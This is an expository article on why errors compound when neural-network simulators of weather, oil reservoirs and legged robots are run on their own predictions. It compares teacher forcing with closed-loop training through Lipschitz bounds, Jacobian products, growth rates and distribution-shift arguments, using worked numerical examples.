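# Error accumulation in autoregressive learned simulators: teacher forcing, closed-loop training and contraction

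## Learned simulators and the two ways to train them

A learned simulator is a neural network that predicts a system's next state from its present one. The network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes until the formula reproduces recorded examples. Each example pairs the system's state at one moment with its state a fixed time later. The network's output has the same form as its input, so the trained simulator uses each prediction as its next input and can produce a forecast of any length. Models that work this way are called autoregressive.

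Each pass through the network adds a small error, and the next pass starts from that inaccurate output. Parthipan, Anand and colleagues (2024), in *Defining error accumulation in ML atmospheric simulators*, note that as these errors compound, some simulators become unstable and return meaningless numbers. Others stay stable but drift into trajectories that no longer resemble the real system, which is harder to notice.

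### Why people replace a solver

Numerical solvers, the usual way to simulate a reservoir, a fluid or the atmosphere, step the governing equations forward on a grid. *Sequential Physics-Constrained Neural Operator Forward Modeling for the Norne Reservoir System* (Etienam, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one run of an industrial reservoir solver takes hours to days on a computing cluster, and that fitting a reservoir model to production data may take a thousand to a hundred thousand runs. The paper's neural network, which imitates a solver on the Norne oil field, completes 1,000 runs in under a minute on one graphics processor, about 10,000 times faster than the solver.

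Such figures usually leave out the computation needed to create the network. For a second reservoir, Etienam, Blom and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Physics-Informed Neural-Operator Surrogates…*, report a speed-up of about 2,500 times per run, which falls below 10 once they count the training and the reference solver runs. Even the per-run figure is hard to reconcile with their reported times of four to five minutes for a solver run and 0.579 seconds for the network, which give a ratio of roughly 400 to 500. The network saves a lot of computing time if it is used for very many runs, but it may not save any if it is used for only a few.

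Weather forecasters already use learned simulators. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) put its learned model, the AIFS, into operation beside its physics-based system on 25 February 2025, and ECMWF (2025) reported that it beats leading physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%. The ensemble version, which produces slightly different forecasts to show the range of possible weather, runs over ten times faster than the physics-based system and uses about a thousandth of the energy, according to ECMWF. The AIFS still depends on physics-based modelling. Its starting state comes from physics-based data assimilation, which blends observations with a model run. Its training data have a similar origin. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) names ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, as the main source for models of this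 kind.

Some systems have no adequate solver for a learned simulator to replace. Hess, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Teacher Forcing for Learning Chaotic Dynamics*, give the brain and social networks as examples. Researchers have only a rudimentary knowledge of the equations governing these systems, so they have to build models from measurements. The problem is milder in robotics, where Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, describe a shift from estimating a few physical quantities, such as the mass of a part, to learning the whole step from data.

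For example, Singh (2026), in *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, examined the Robotic World Model, a network that simulates the physics of the four-legged robot ANYmal D. The developers use the network to train a walking controller for 100 steps at a time, or two seconds of simulated motion. They trained the network itself on runs of only 8 steps, and their released evaluation code runs it for 368.

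### States, maps and errors

The state is the list of numbers that describes the simulated system at one time, and xₙ is the state after n steps. For the atmosphere, the list holds quantities such as wind, temperature and pressure at every point of a grid. For Norne, it holds the pressure and the shares of water, oil and gas in each of 113,344 grid cells, about 450,000 numbers in all. A full Norne run of 30 steps covers 3,298 days. For ANYmal D, the list holds 45 numbers (the body's velocities, the direction of gravity, and the angle, speed and torque of each of 12 joints), and each step lasts a fiftieth of a second.

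The true map F takes the true state one step forward:

xₙ₊₁ = F(xₙ)

For Norne, F is the solver. At each step it solves a large system of equations for the new state, and Etienam and colleagues prove that exactly one solution exists under a condition on those equations. Error here means distance from the solver, so a model that imitated the solver perfectly would reproduce its errors about the rock. For weather, F is the atmosphere as the historical record shows it, and the record doesn't contain what the atmosphere would have done from a state that never occurred. The recorded state also may not determine the next one exactly, because a grid leaves out fine detail. Parthipan and colleagues treat the resulting error as a limit of the data, separate from the faults of the model.

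The learned map G is the neural network that approximates F over one step. Both maps usually take other inputs that the user knows in advance, such as well flow rates or joint commands, which the formulas here omit. Many networks predict the change in the state instead of the new state, in which case G adds that change to its input. Some also need a window of past states (32 in the Robotic World Model). The definitions still apply to these networks if xₙ stands for the whole window and any internal memory.

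A rollout is a run of G on its own outputs. With x̂ₙ for the predicted state after n steps, it starts from a true state and repeats one operation:

x̂₀ = x₀, and then x̂ₙ₊₁ = G(x̂ₙ)

The user supplies new well rates or joint commands at every step, but the simulator receives the true state only at the start. The number of steps, T, is the horizon.

To compare two states one needs a norm, written ‖v‖, which condenses a list of numbers v into a single size. Ordinary length is the commonest choice. Etienam and colleagues weight each grid cell by its pore volume, so that an error counts in proportion to the fluid the cell can hold, while Singh divides each of the 45 numbers by its typical spread and averages the absolute errors. The choice affects every figure that follows from it. Two errors then need separate names:

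- The one-step error at a state x is ‖G(x) − F(x)‖. Along a true trajectory its value at xₙ is eₙ = ‖G(xₙ) − xₙ₊₁‖, and ε denotes an upper bound on it.
- The rollout error after n steps is δₙ = ‖x̂ₙ − xₙ‖.

The rollout error and the one-step error are equal after the first step, δ₁ = e₀, because the rollout starts from a true state. They differ from the second step on, because eₙ is the one-step error of G at the true state xₙ, whereas the rollout applies G to the predicted state x̂ₙ.

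How much that matters depends on how G treats two inputs that lie close together. The Jacobian of G at x is the matrix of its derivatives there, and it tells how a small change in each input number alters each output number. The Lipschitz constant L is the largest factor by which G can stretch the distance between two inputs, that is, the smallest number for which

‖G(x) − G(y)‖ ≤ L ‖x − y‖

holds for all x and y in a stated region. Take a state that consists of one number and the map G(x) = ax. The derivative is a everywhere, so the Jacobian is the one-by-one matrix a. Two inputs x and y land at ax and ay, a distance |a| |x − y| apart, so L = |a|. Both are the size of a. With a = 0.9, inputs one unit apart end up 0.9 apart after a step; with a = 1.1 they end up 1.1 apart.

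The Jacobian of a nonlinear map varies with the state, so L depends on the region. The map G(x) = x² has slope 2x, which gives L = 0.8 for inputs between 0 and 0.4 but L = 2 for inputs between 0 and 1. When the state has several components, a map can shrink differences in one direction and stretch them in another, and L is the largest factor by which it scales a difference in any direction. A map with L below 1 brings any two states in the region closer together, which is called contraction.

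### The two losses

Training adjusts the parameters of G to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly the network predicts the recorded trajectories. In teacher forcing, the network makes every prediction from the true previous state, while in closed-loop training, also called rollout or autoregressive training, it uses its own previous prediction instead.

| | Teacher forcing | Closed-loop training |
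|---|---|---|
| Input at step n | true state xₙ | prediction x̂ₙ |
| Target at step n | xₙ₊₁ | xₙ₊₁ |
| Loss | (1/T) Σ ‖G(xₙ) − xₙ₊₁‖² | (1/T) Σ ‖G(x̂ₙ) − xₙ₊₁‖² |

The sums run over n from 0 to T − 1 and are averaged over all trajectories in the data. Etienam and colleagues use this pair but divide each squared error by the squared size of the target.

The two formulas differ only in the input to G, which is the recorded state xₙ in teacher forcing and the predicted state x̂ₙ in closed-loop training. If G reproduces every recorded step exactly, then x̂₁ = x₁, hence x̂₂ = x₂ and so on, and both losses are zero. Conversely, if the closed-loop loss is zero, every one-step prediction along the record is correct. The two methods therefore differ only in how they rank imperfect networks. Teacher forcing ranks them by the mean square of the one-step errors eₙ, and closed-loop training by the mean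 square of the rollout errors δₙ.

The two methods also differ in how hard the loss is to minimise. Training follows the gradient, the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to the parameters. In a rollout, changing a parameter alters the first prediction, which alters the second, and so on, so the gradient contains products of Jacobians, with one factor for each step in between. For G(x) = ax, the sensitivity of x̂ₙ to the starting value is aⁿ. Over 50 steps that is about 117 for a = 1.1 and about 0.005 for a = 0.9, so the contributions from distant steps can dominate the gradient or become negligible. Under teacher forcing, the input xₙ is recorded data and doesn't depend on the parameters, so these products disappear. Hess and colleagues show this by blending the two methods, taking a fraction α of each input from the true state and the rest from the prediction. Each step back in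 time multiplies the gradient by 1 − α, so at α = 1, which is full teacher forcing, no gradient passes between steps.

### How teacher forcing became the default

Teacher forcing comes from the study of recurrent neural networks in the 1980s. A recurrent network feeds part of its own activity back into itself at the next time step, and the usual way to train one, backpropagation through time, carries the gradient back through every step of the run. Williams and Zipser (1989), in *A Learning Algorithm for Continually Running Fully Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave the best-known account of teacher forcing, which replaces a unit's actual output with the correct value, wherever one exists, before computing the next step. They said the technique was already in frequent use, in a passage quoted in Machine Learning Mastery's *What is Teacher Forcing for Recurrent Neural Networks?* Pearlmutter (1988)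 had already used the name in *Learning State Space Trajectories in Recurrent Neural Networks*, which lists teacher forcing among the elaborations of a related training method.

Early experience with teacher forcing was mixed. In a later survey, *Dynamic Recurrent Neural Networks*, Pearlmutter (1990) wrote that Williams and Zipser had found radically shorter training times, while others, whose networks had more hidden units (internal units with no target value of their own), had reported difficulties. He also noted that teacher forcing works most cleanly when a network's only feedback runs from its outputs to its inputs. Forcing the outputs then removes every loop, so backpropagation through a single time step is enough. A learned simulator that outputs the full state and has no other memory is such a network. If a simulator also has internal memory, that memory still connects one time step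 to the next, even when the state inputs are the true values.

Teacher forcing has practical advantages because it does not feed the model's predictions back as inputs. As Jansen (2018) explains in *Hands-On Machine Learning for Algorithmic Trading*, the time steps become independent and can train in parallel, whereas a rollout has to compute them in order. Teacher forcing also uses less memory, and Parthipan and colleagues identify the extra computation and memory as the main drawback of training on rollouts. Optimisation tends to be steadier, partly because the gradient contains no long products and partly because the inputs stay fixed while the network changes, whereas in closed-loop training a poor early network produces poor inputs for itself. Teacher forcing can also learn from separate before-and-after pairs, without whole trajectories. In robot learning, where data often come in that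 form, Lambert and colleagues call one-step models central to the recent successes of planning with learned dynamics.

Control engineers had faced the same choice when fitting a model to the recorded inputs and outputs of an unknown machine or process (a "plant"). A parallel model feeds back its own past outputs, as in closed-loop training, while a series-parallel model uses the plant's past outputs, as in teacher forcing. Narendra and Parthasarathy (1990), in *Identification and Control of Dynamical Systems Using Neural Networks*, preferred the series-parallel form for neural networks. If the plant is stable, the signals stay bounded during training, and because the model has no feedback loop, ordinary backpropagation suffices. With the parallel form, they had no guarantee that the parameters would converge, and after two decades of work nobody knew the conditions for convergence even in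 the linear case.

They still wanted a model that could run on its own after training. They assumed that if the output error became small in training, the series-parallel model could be replaced by a parallel one "without serious consequences". This worked in their simulations. One trained network, running on its own outputs without external input, followed the same trajectories as the plant from a range of starting points. But these plants had one or two outputs and were assumed from the outset to be stable. Stability can't be assumed for an atmosphere or an oil reservoir, yet a user of a learned simulator makes the same swap every time a network trained on true states starts a rollout. When does a small one-step error imply a small rollout error?

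## How one-step errors build up over a rollout

At step n + 1, the simulator returns G(x̂ₙ), while the true state is F(xₙ). These states have different maps and different inputs. A bound on the rollout error has to separate the effects of these two differences, which requires an intermediate state that shares its map with one state and its input with the other. Either G(xₙ) or F(x̂ₙ) can be used, and they lead to different inequalities.

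### Two ways to split the error

The first derivation adds and subtracts G(xₙ), the learned map at the true state:

δₙ₊₁ = ‖G(x̂ₙ) − F(xₙ)‖

= ‖G(x̂ₙ) − G(xₙ) + G(xₙ) − F(xₙ)‖

≤ ‖G(x̂ₙ) − G(xₙ)‖ + ‖G(xₙ) − F(xₙ)‖

≤ L_G δₙ + eₙ

The third line follows from the triangle inequality (the length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths), and the fourth from the definition of L_G, the learned map's Lipschitz constant. So the new error is at most L_G times the old error, plus the one-step error at the true state. Sankaran, Wang and Perdikaris (2026) derive this form of the bound in *Small Models, Strong Priors* for networks that imitate solvers of physical equations. *ATLAS* (2026), which concerns learned simulators for planning, specifies that L_G has to hold on all the true and predicted states being compared.

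The second derivation adds and subtracts F(x̂ₙ), the true map at the predicted state:

δₙ₊₁ ≤ ‖G(x̂ₙ) − F(x̂ₙ)‖ + ‖F(x̂ₙ) − F(xₙ)‖

≤ êₙ + L_F δₙ

Here L_F is the Lipschitz constant of the true map, and êₙ = ‖G(x̂ₙ) − F(x̂ₙ)‖ is the one-step error at the state the rollout visits. Chen and Deng (2026) use this version in *Flow Marching for a Generative PDE Foundation Model*.

Developers usually test a simulator on recorded trajectories held out of training. These trajectories give eₙ directly, so L_G is the only unknown in the first form. Developers can compute the Jacobian of G at any chosen state, but L_G is the largest factor over a region that includes the predicted states, so sampling states gives only a lower bound on it. A low test error doesn't put an upper bound on L_G either.

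In the second form, L_F is a property of the system, so the choice of network doesn't affect it. Held-out data can't be used to measure êₙ, because they contain no true successors of the states that the simulator produced. If F is a solver, one can restart it from x̂ₙ, which takes one solver step and works only if the solver accepts the state. Nobody can restart the real atmosphere from x̂ₙ. Published proofs tend to make assumptions about êₙ instead. Chen and Deng assume that the relative accuracy reached in training also holds at every state of the rollout. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) assumes an error bound on a set that contains the visited states, and *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) assumes one for all states and actions. The theorems are correct, but a one-step test on recorded states can't establish that their assumptions hold.

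The two forms can account for the same error differently. Suppose the true map is F(x) = 1.1x, the model is G(x) = 0.9x, and both start from x₀ = 1. After ten steps the true state is 2.59 and the predicted state is 0.35, so the rollout error is 2.24. In the first form, the stretching factor is 0.9, which shrinks earlier errors, but the one-step error at the true states grows from 0.2 to 0.47. In the second, the stretching factor is 1.1, which amplifies earlier errors, but the one-step error at the visited states falls from 0.2 to 0.08. Both sums equal the rollout error. Judging that error therefore requires both the stretching factor and the one-step error from the same form.

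### From one step to many

The rollout starts from a true state, so δ₀ = 0. Applying the first form repeatedly, and writing L for L_G, gives

δ₁ ≤ e₀

δ₂ ≤ L e₀ + e₁

δ₃ ≤ L² e₀ + L e₁ + e₂

and in general

δₙ ≤ Σ Lⁿ⁻¹⁻ʲ eⱼ, with j running from 0 to n − 1.

The error made at step j passes through all n − 1 − j later steps, each of which can multiply it by up to L. The second form unrolls in the same way, with L_F and êⱼ. If the starting state is inexact, as it always is for weather, the sum has a further term, Lⁿδ₀.

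Suppose now that no one-step error exceeds ε. The bound becomes ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹), a geometric sum with three regimes:

- For L < 1 it equals ε(1 − Lⁿ)/(1 − L), which stays below ε/(1 − L) however long the rollout.
- For L = 1 it equals nε and grows in proportion to the number of steps.
- For L > 1 it equals ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1) and grows exponentially.

With ε = 0.01 the bound takes these values:

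| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | just under 0.1 | 1.0 | about 1,378 |

After ten steps the three cases are still similar enough that a short test would hardly tell them apart. A better network that cuts ε to a tenth has a very different effect in each case. At L = 0.9, it lowers the ceiling from 0.1 to 0.01. At L = 1, the rollout can run ten times as long before the bound reaches a given level. At L = 1.1, it adds only about 24 steps, because 1.1²⁴ is roughly 10.

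Lambert and colleagues observed the first regime when they trained networks on linear systems with three-dimensional states. They varied the systems' eigenvalues, the factors by which a matrix scales vectors along certain directions. When the eigenvalues had magnitudes well below 1, the prediction error soon levelled off. It rose sharply as the magnitudes approached 1, and above 1 the systems diverged too fast for them to plot the error.

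Two models with similar one-step errors can have very different rollout errors. Sankaran and colleagues compared their network WaveLiT, which has 9.5 million parameters, with Walrus, which has 1.2 billion, on simulations of a fluid heated from below. Relative to the fluid's own variability, the one-step error was 0.0065 for WaveLiT before any training on rollouts and 0.0059 for Walrus. Averaged over the first 20 steps of a rollout, the errors were 1.44 for WaveLiT and 0.099 for Walrus. Always predicting the average state would give an error of 1, so WaveLiT did worse than that, while Walrus remained useful. The two forms of the recursion allow two explanations, and we can't tell from these figures whether WaveLiT amplified errors more or was less accurate at the states it visited.

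### Why the bound is a worst case

The triangle inequality covers the case where all the errors point the same way, but often they don't. If the state is a scalar, L = 1, and the one-step errors are independent with mean zero and a typical size of 0.01, their variances add. After 100 steps, the typical rollout error is then 0.01 × √100 = 0.1, a tenth of the bound. If instead F(x) = x and G(x) = x + 0.01, every step adds the same bias, and after 100 steps the error is exactly 1.0. This equals the bound, so no bound that uses only ε and L can be tighter.

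Randomness in the errors reduces the total error much less when L exceeds 1. In the same one-number setting with L = 1.1, independent errors of typical size 0.01 produce a rollout error of about 300 after 100 steps. This is about 22% of the bound of 1,378, but still large enough to make the rollout useless. The earliest errors dominate the total, and there are too few of them to average out.

Whether real one-step errors behave more like noise or more like a bias is an empirical question. In *Eigenanalysis framework for autoregressive neural emulators of multi-scale chaotic dynamics*, Ainslie, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026) trained 29 networks on the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a standard chaotic test problem. In 27 of them, the network estimates the state's rate of change, and a numerical integrator like those in conventional solvers turns this into a step. For these 27, the rollout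 error after 2 and 11 steps was close to 2 and 11 times the first one-step error. The pattern held less closely at 101 steps and no longer held at 1,001. The researchers also fitted the error over the first 100 steps to a power of time. Three of these networks with ordinary training had exponents between 0.946 and 0.998, close to the 1 expected from a constant bias and well above the 0.5 expected from independent errors.

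The likely reason is the very short time step, a thousandth of a time unit. The state hardly changes between steps, so the network makes nearly the same error at the next step. Errors may cancel more in a simulator with longer steps, but its developer has to check this.

The accumulated error can also shrink during a rollout. For a linear learned map, *Semigroup-JEPA* (2026) replaces the inequality with an exact signed recursion and notes that the error need not grow steadily with the horizon. At L = 1, an error of +0.01 followed by one of −0.01 gives a total error of zero.

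The Lipschitz step can loosen the error bound far more than the triangle inequality does. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, studied networks that predict the state of connected nodes. They estimated a stretching factor by multiplying the largest eigenvalue of the connection matrix by the norms of the network's weight matrices. For 50 nodes that are all connected to one another, the factor was 224.9, which would allow the error after 32 steps to be more than 10⁷² times the one-step error. The median squared error they measured after 32 steps was 0.00017, the lowest among seven kinds of graph. The factor was also a poor predictor of rollout error across graphs, since none of the runs diverged on the two kinds with the highest factors, whereas all three diverged on a kind with a factor of 24.3. Part of the gap between the bound and the measured error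 may come from the estimate, which uses the raw connection matrix, while the representative network in the paper rescales that matrix first.

### Products of Jacobians

A single L records only the greatest possible stretch. A sharper account follows what the map does to the actual error along the actual trajectory. This requires signed quantities. Let dₙ = x̂ₙ − xₙ be the rollout error as a list of numbers, gₙ = G(xₙ) − xₙ₊₁ the one-step error in the same form, and Jₙ the Jacobian of G at xₙ. Expanding G around the true state gives

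dₙ₊₁ = Jₙ dₙ + gₙ + rₙ

where rₙ is whatever the linear approximation leaves out. If M is the Lipschitz constant of the Jacobian, then ‖rₙ‖ ≤ (M/2)‖dₙ‖², so the remainder is negligible while the rollout stays close to the truth. Unrolling from d₀ = 0 gives

dₙ = Σ Jₙ₋₁ Jₙ₋₂ … Jⱼ₊₁ (gⱼ + rⱼ), with j running from 0 to n − 1.

For the last term, j = n − 1, the product is empty, so the error enters unchanged. A product of matrices replaces the power Lⁿ⁻¹⁻ʲ in the earlier bound, and these matrices can turn an error from a direction in which it grows to one in which it shrinks.

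The difference can be large even for a linear map. Take the map that sends (u, v) to (0.5u + v, 0.5v). Its largest stretch in one step is about 1.21, so the bound allows a difference to grow by 1.21¹⁰, or 6.6 times, over ten steps. The product of the ten Jacobians in fact shrinks every difference to at most 0.02 of its original size. A difference in v first feeds into u and grows, and then both components die out, because the eigenvalues are 0.5. Lambert and colleagues' test systems have this same structure, which explains how their errors could level off even where L in the ordinary norm exceeded 1. (A different norm can bring L below 1 here.)

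In *Beyond One-Step Accuracy*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how many steps the linear part of the formula stays accurate for. They used LeWM, a network that predicts compressed camera images for planning, and reconstructed its rollout error from only the one-step errors and the Jacobians. The reconstruction missed about 10% of the error at 5 steps and 49% at 20. Some of this gap may come from errors carried through the few earlier states that LeWM also reads, which the reconstruction ignored, rather than from nonlinearity. The largest stretch also varied considerably with the current state, even under a fixed sequence of actions, so no single number would describe this network well.

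Their own network, SALT, computes the next state as a matrix times the present state plus a vector, both set by the action. This structure makes rₙ exactly zero. SALT's one-step error was 1.48 to 2.19 times LeWM's, yet it completed 92.7% of the planning tasks, compared with 82.7% for LeWM. SALT also trained on its own rollouts, so we can't attribute the whole improvement to its structure. But the result shows that a network with a larger eₙ can still be a better simulator for planning.

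### The growth rate

The growth rate condenses the product of Jacobians into one number, the average exponential rate at which a very small difference between two runs grows or shrinks. If the difference has size s₀ at the start and sₙ after n steps of length Δt, the growth rate is

λ = ln(sₙ/s₀) / (nΔt)

The finite-time Lyapunov exponent, λ, is the average exponential rate at which a small difference between two trajectories grows over a given time. The leading exponent describes the fastest-growing direction, and almost any starting difference soon turns towards that direction. A positive value means that small differences grow. For example, if a difference grows by a factor of 1.1 per step at 50 steps per second, λ is 50 ln 1.1, or about 4.8 per second, and the difference doubles every 0.15 seconds.

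Benettin's method finds λ without multiplying the matrices. It starts two runs of the simulator a tiny distance apart and gives both the same external inputs. After each step, it records the logarithm of the factor by which the distance has changed, then rescales the difference between the runs to its original size, keeping its direction. The average of the logarithms, divided by Δt, is the growth rate λ. Without the rescaling, a growing difference would soon be too large for the linear approximation. Singh applied the method to the Robotic World Model by perturbing the network's internal state and sending both copies the same joint commands.

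This calculation is easy to run because it needs no recorded future states, but it measures only how the simulator treats existing errors, not the size of new ones. A network that returned the same state for every input would erase all differences in one step and still be useless as a simulator. The growth rate is also an average along one run, so a negative value doesn't prove contraction over a whole region. The two runs follow the simulator's own trajectory, whereas the error formula takes its Jacobians at the true states, so the calculation and the formula agree only while the rollout is still close to the truth.

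Ainslie and colleagues use a measure related to the growth rate but quicker to compute. They compute the Jacobian once, at the starting state, and divide the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue by Δt. Combined with the size of the one-step error, this measure predicted the rollout error after ten steps well for the networks with an explicit numerical integrator. However, they point out that the eigenvalues were so close to 1 (about 1.0002) that amplification contributed less than 0.1% of the prediction. The test therefore confirmed that one-step errors add up, but it barely tested the effect of amplification.

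### Consistency without stability

Numerical analysts met the same recursion long before neural networks, and ordinary solvers survive it even though their L is often above 1. Suppose that a solver with step length Δt makes a one-step error of at most CΔt² and stretches differences by at most 1 + KΔt, for some constants C and K. Reaching time T takes T/Δt steps, over which the stretching factors multiply to at most e^(KT), however short the steps are. The geometric sum then gives

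δ ≤ (C/K)(e^(KT) − 1) Δt

and the error at time T vanishes as Δt goes to zero. The argument needs two properties. Consistency means that the one-step error shrinks faster than the step length. Stability means that the total stretching over a fixed time stays bounded as the steps get shorter and more numerous. Together they give convergence to the true solution. For linear multistep methods, a large family of solvers that compute each state from several earlier ones, Dahlquist's equivalence theorem makes the two properties necessary as well as sufficient, as *On Tuning Neural ODE for Stability, Consistency and Faster Convergence* (2023) sets out.

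For a learned map, a small one-step error on held-out data corresponds only loosely to consistency, because the data fix Δt and training always leaves some error. Teacher forcing does not ensure stability. Two of Ainslie and colleagues' 29 networks predicted the next state directly, and the Jacobian of the better one amplified errors by about 5% per step. One time unit contains a thousand steps, so at that rate an error would grow by a factor of 1.05¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10²¹. In practice, the error of both networks grew until the forecast had no relation to the true state.

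Learning the rate of change instead of the next state recovers part of the classical argument. Farenga and Manzoni (2026), in *Learning to evolve by matching velocities*, prove a continuous-time version of the first recursion. If the learned rate of change has Lipschitz constant Λ on a region that contains both the true and the predicted trajectory, then up to time T the rollout error is at most

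(e^(ΛT) − 1)/Λ × (the largest error in the rate of change along the true trajectory).

The second factor involves only true states, so training can reduce it without running the simulator, but this doesn't control the multiplier Λ. Farenga and Manzoni note that Λ is smallest for a network that predicts no change, so a careless penalty on Λ would pull the simulator towards doing the same.

The bound also does not account for contraction. A Lipschitz constant is never negative, so the multiplier is always at least T and the bound never levels off. If the learned rate of change is −x, the difference between any two trajectories shrinks as e^(−t), yet Λ = 1 and the multiplier grows exponentially. The same reservation applies to *Autoregression-Free Neural Operators for Time-Dependent PDEs* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2026), whose method compresses the state and then advances it with a learned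 rate of change. The method still feeds each compressed state into the next step, although the paper presents it as an escape from autoregressive error growth, and the paper's bound is the first recursion with L = 1 + ΛΔt. Since the recursion remains, the measured improvement, 50 to 85% lower error at 100 steps than the best competing network, must come from smaller values of ε and L in the compressed space.

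An integrator doesn't guarantee a small Λ either. Ainslie and colleagues calculate that Euler's method, the simplest integrator, would be unstable by a factor of about a thousand if applied to the exact linear part of their equation at the same step length. Their networks stayed stable because they had learned the fine scales inaccurately, with a rate of change much smoother than the real one.

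## Why a model trained on true states can fail on its own predictions

Teacher forcing reduces the one-step error at recorded states. That accuracy carries over to a rollout only if the network also behaves well on nearby states, and the training data may contain almost no information about those.

### Different inputs in training and in use

Starting states vary from run to run, so the true state xₙ after n steps has a probability distribution μₙ, and the predicted state x̂ₙ has a distribution μ̂ₙ. Teacher forcing minimises the average error over μₙ, but the user needs a low average error over μ̂ₙ. A difference between the input distributions in training and in use is called distribution shift, or covariate shift. When the model's own outputs cause the shift, researchers often call it exposure bias, a term from language modelling.

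List, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiability in Unrolled Training of Neural Physics Simulators on Transient Dynamics*, use attractors to explain why some shift is unavoidable. An attractor is a set of states that nearby trajectories approach and then never leave. If the solver runs for a while before recording starts, all the recorded states lie on the true system's attractor. No network reproduces the solver exactly, so the network has a somewhat different attractor, and a long rollout reaches states that the recording doesn't contain.

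Feeding a model its own predictions need not do any harm, because a network can be accurate on states it never saw in training. Its accuracy on those states depends on how its output changes as the input moves away from the training data.

### When the data leave the map undetermined

Suppose the state consists of two numbers, the true map is F(x, y) = (0.9x, 0.5y), and every recorded state has y = 0. Training produces the learned map

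G(x, y) = (0.9x, ay + 0.001)

for some number a. On the recorded states the term ay is zero, so the one-step error is 0.001 whatever the value of a. The derivative of the teacher-forced loss with respect to a is therefore zero, and training leaves a at its initial value. More recordings of the same kind wouldn't change this, and a test on held-out recordings wouldn't reveal it.

In a rollout, the offset of 0.001 moves the state off the line y = 0 at the first step, and from then on a matters. The true y stays at zero, so the error in y after n steps is 0.001(1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹):

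| a | One-step error on the data | Error after 10 steps | After 20 steps | After 30 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.030 |
| 1.3 | 0.001 | 0.043 | 0.63 | 8.7 |

The inputs leave the training data in all three cases, but the rollout fails badly only with a = 1.3. With a = 0.5, the one-step error at the visited states stays at 0.001. With a = 1.3, it rises to about 5.4 by the thirtieth step, because the gap between G and F widens with y.

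A small spread in the recorded values of y would be enough to determine a. If these values had mean zero and standard deviation s, the mean squared one-step error would be (a − 0.5)²s² + 0.001². For a = 1.3, a standard deviation of 0.00125 would double the loss, and one of 0.01 would make it 65 times as large. But the true system halves y at every step, so a recording that starts at y = 0.01 is down to 0.00001 after ten steps. Recorded states therefore vary least in the directions that the real system damps most strongly, and they provide little evidence that the network should damp those directions too.

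Training data are likely to be sparse for large simulators because each state contains so many numbers. A Norne state has about 340,000 independent numbers, counting only two of the three fluid shares in each cell because the three add up to one. A thousand training runs of 30 steps would supply 30,000 input states, which can vary in at most 30,000 independent directions. This count overstates the problem for networks that apply the same weights throughout the grid, because what they learn in one place also applies elsewhere. Even so, the architecture and initial weights, rather than the data, determine much of the network's behaviour away from the recorded states.

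In *A Constitutive Markov Physics-Informed Neural Operator (MPNO) for Autoregressive Stability*, Du, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the stress in concrete as a projectile enters it. Relative one-step errors were 0.742 for a network built on wavelets, 0.721 for one built on Fourier modes and 0.730 for their own design. When the networks ran on their own outputs, the wavelet network diverged to infinity in every test run, while the other two stayed bounded. Du and colleagues blame the lack of a built-in limit on how much the wavelet network amplifies errors. The Fourier network has no such limit either, and they attribute its stability to its initial weights and the course of its training. None of these networks was accurate even over one step (predicting zero everywhere would score 1), so the experiment shows only that the one-step error did not reveal which network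 was unstable.

### The shift as a distance between distributions

The Wasserstein distance measures how far apart μₙ and μ̂ₙ are. If each distribution is a pile of sand spread over the possible states, it is the smallest average distance the sand has to travel to turn one pile into the other. Formally, one considers every way of pairing a random state X from the distribution μ with a random state Y from the distribution ν, and takes the pairing with the smallest average distance:

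W₁(μ, ν) = min E‖X − Y‖

The variant W₂ averages the squared distances and takes the square root at the end.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, show why the Wasserstein distance suits simulators. Suppose the real system moves a state left or right at random by c₁, and the model does the same by c₂. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is infinite and the total variation distance is 1, its maximum, whenever c₂ differs from c₁, however slightly. The Wasserstein distance is |c₁ − c₂|, so it shrinks as c₂ approaches c₁.

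In Theorem 4.1 of their Norne paper, Etienam and colleagues prove that

W₂(μ̂ₙ, μₙ) ≤ ε(Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1) for L ≠ 1,

where L is the Lipschitz constant of the learned map. This is the same geometric sum that bounds the rollout error, and for good reason. Running both maps from the same starting states pairs each predicted state with a true one, and the distances in this pairing are the rollout errors. The best pairing can't do worse. It can do much better, though: a weather simulator that produced realistic storms on the wrong days would have a large rollout error and a small Wasserstein distance.

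The theorem requires the one-step error to be at most ε at every admissible state, although the proof uses this only at true states. The stronger requirement excludes the failure in the example above. With a = 1.3, the one-step error is 0.001 on the data but 0.801 at y = 1, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply with ε = 0.001. For networks that do meet the requirement, Asadi and colleagues had already proved a better bound, stated for W₁, that uses the smaller of the learned and true maps' Lipschitz constants. The true map in the example has a constant of 0.9, so any network within 0.001 of it at every state would have a rollout error of at most 0.01 at any horizon, however large its own constant.

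### Why an upper bound can't show that the gap grows

Etienam and colleagues go on to bound the gap between a network's teacher-forced loss and its closed-loop loss over T steps. Their Corollary 4.2 states that for L > 1 and ε > 0 this gap is of the order of

εLᵀ / (T(L − 1)²),

in the strict sense that it lies between two constant multiples of this expression. The upper half of the claim follows from the theorem. For the lower half, they observe that the last term of the sum is already about this large. But that sum is the upper bound, and a large term in an upper bound doesn't make the gap itself large.

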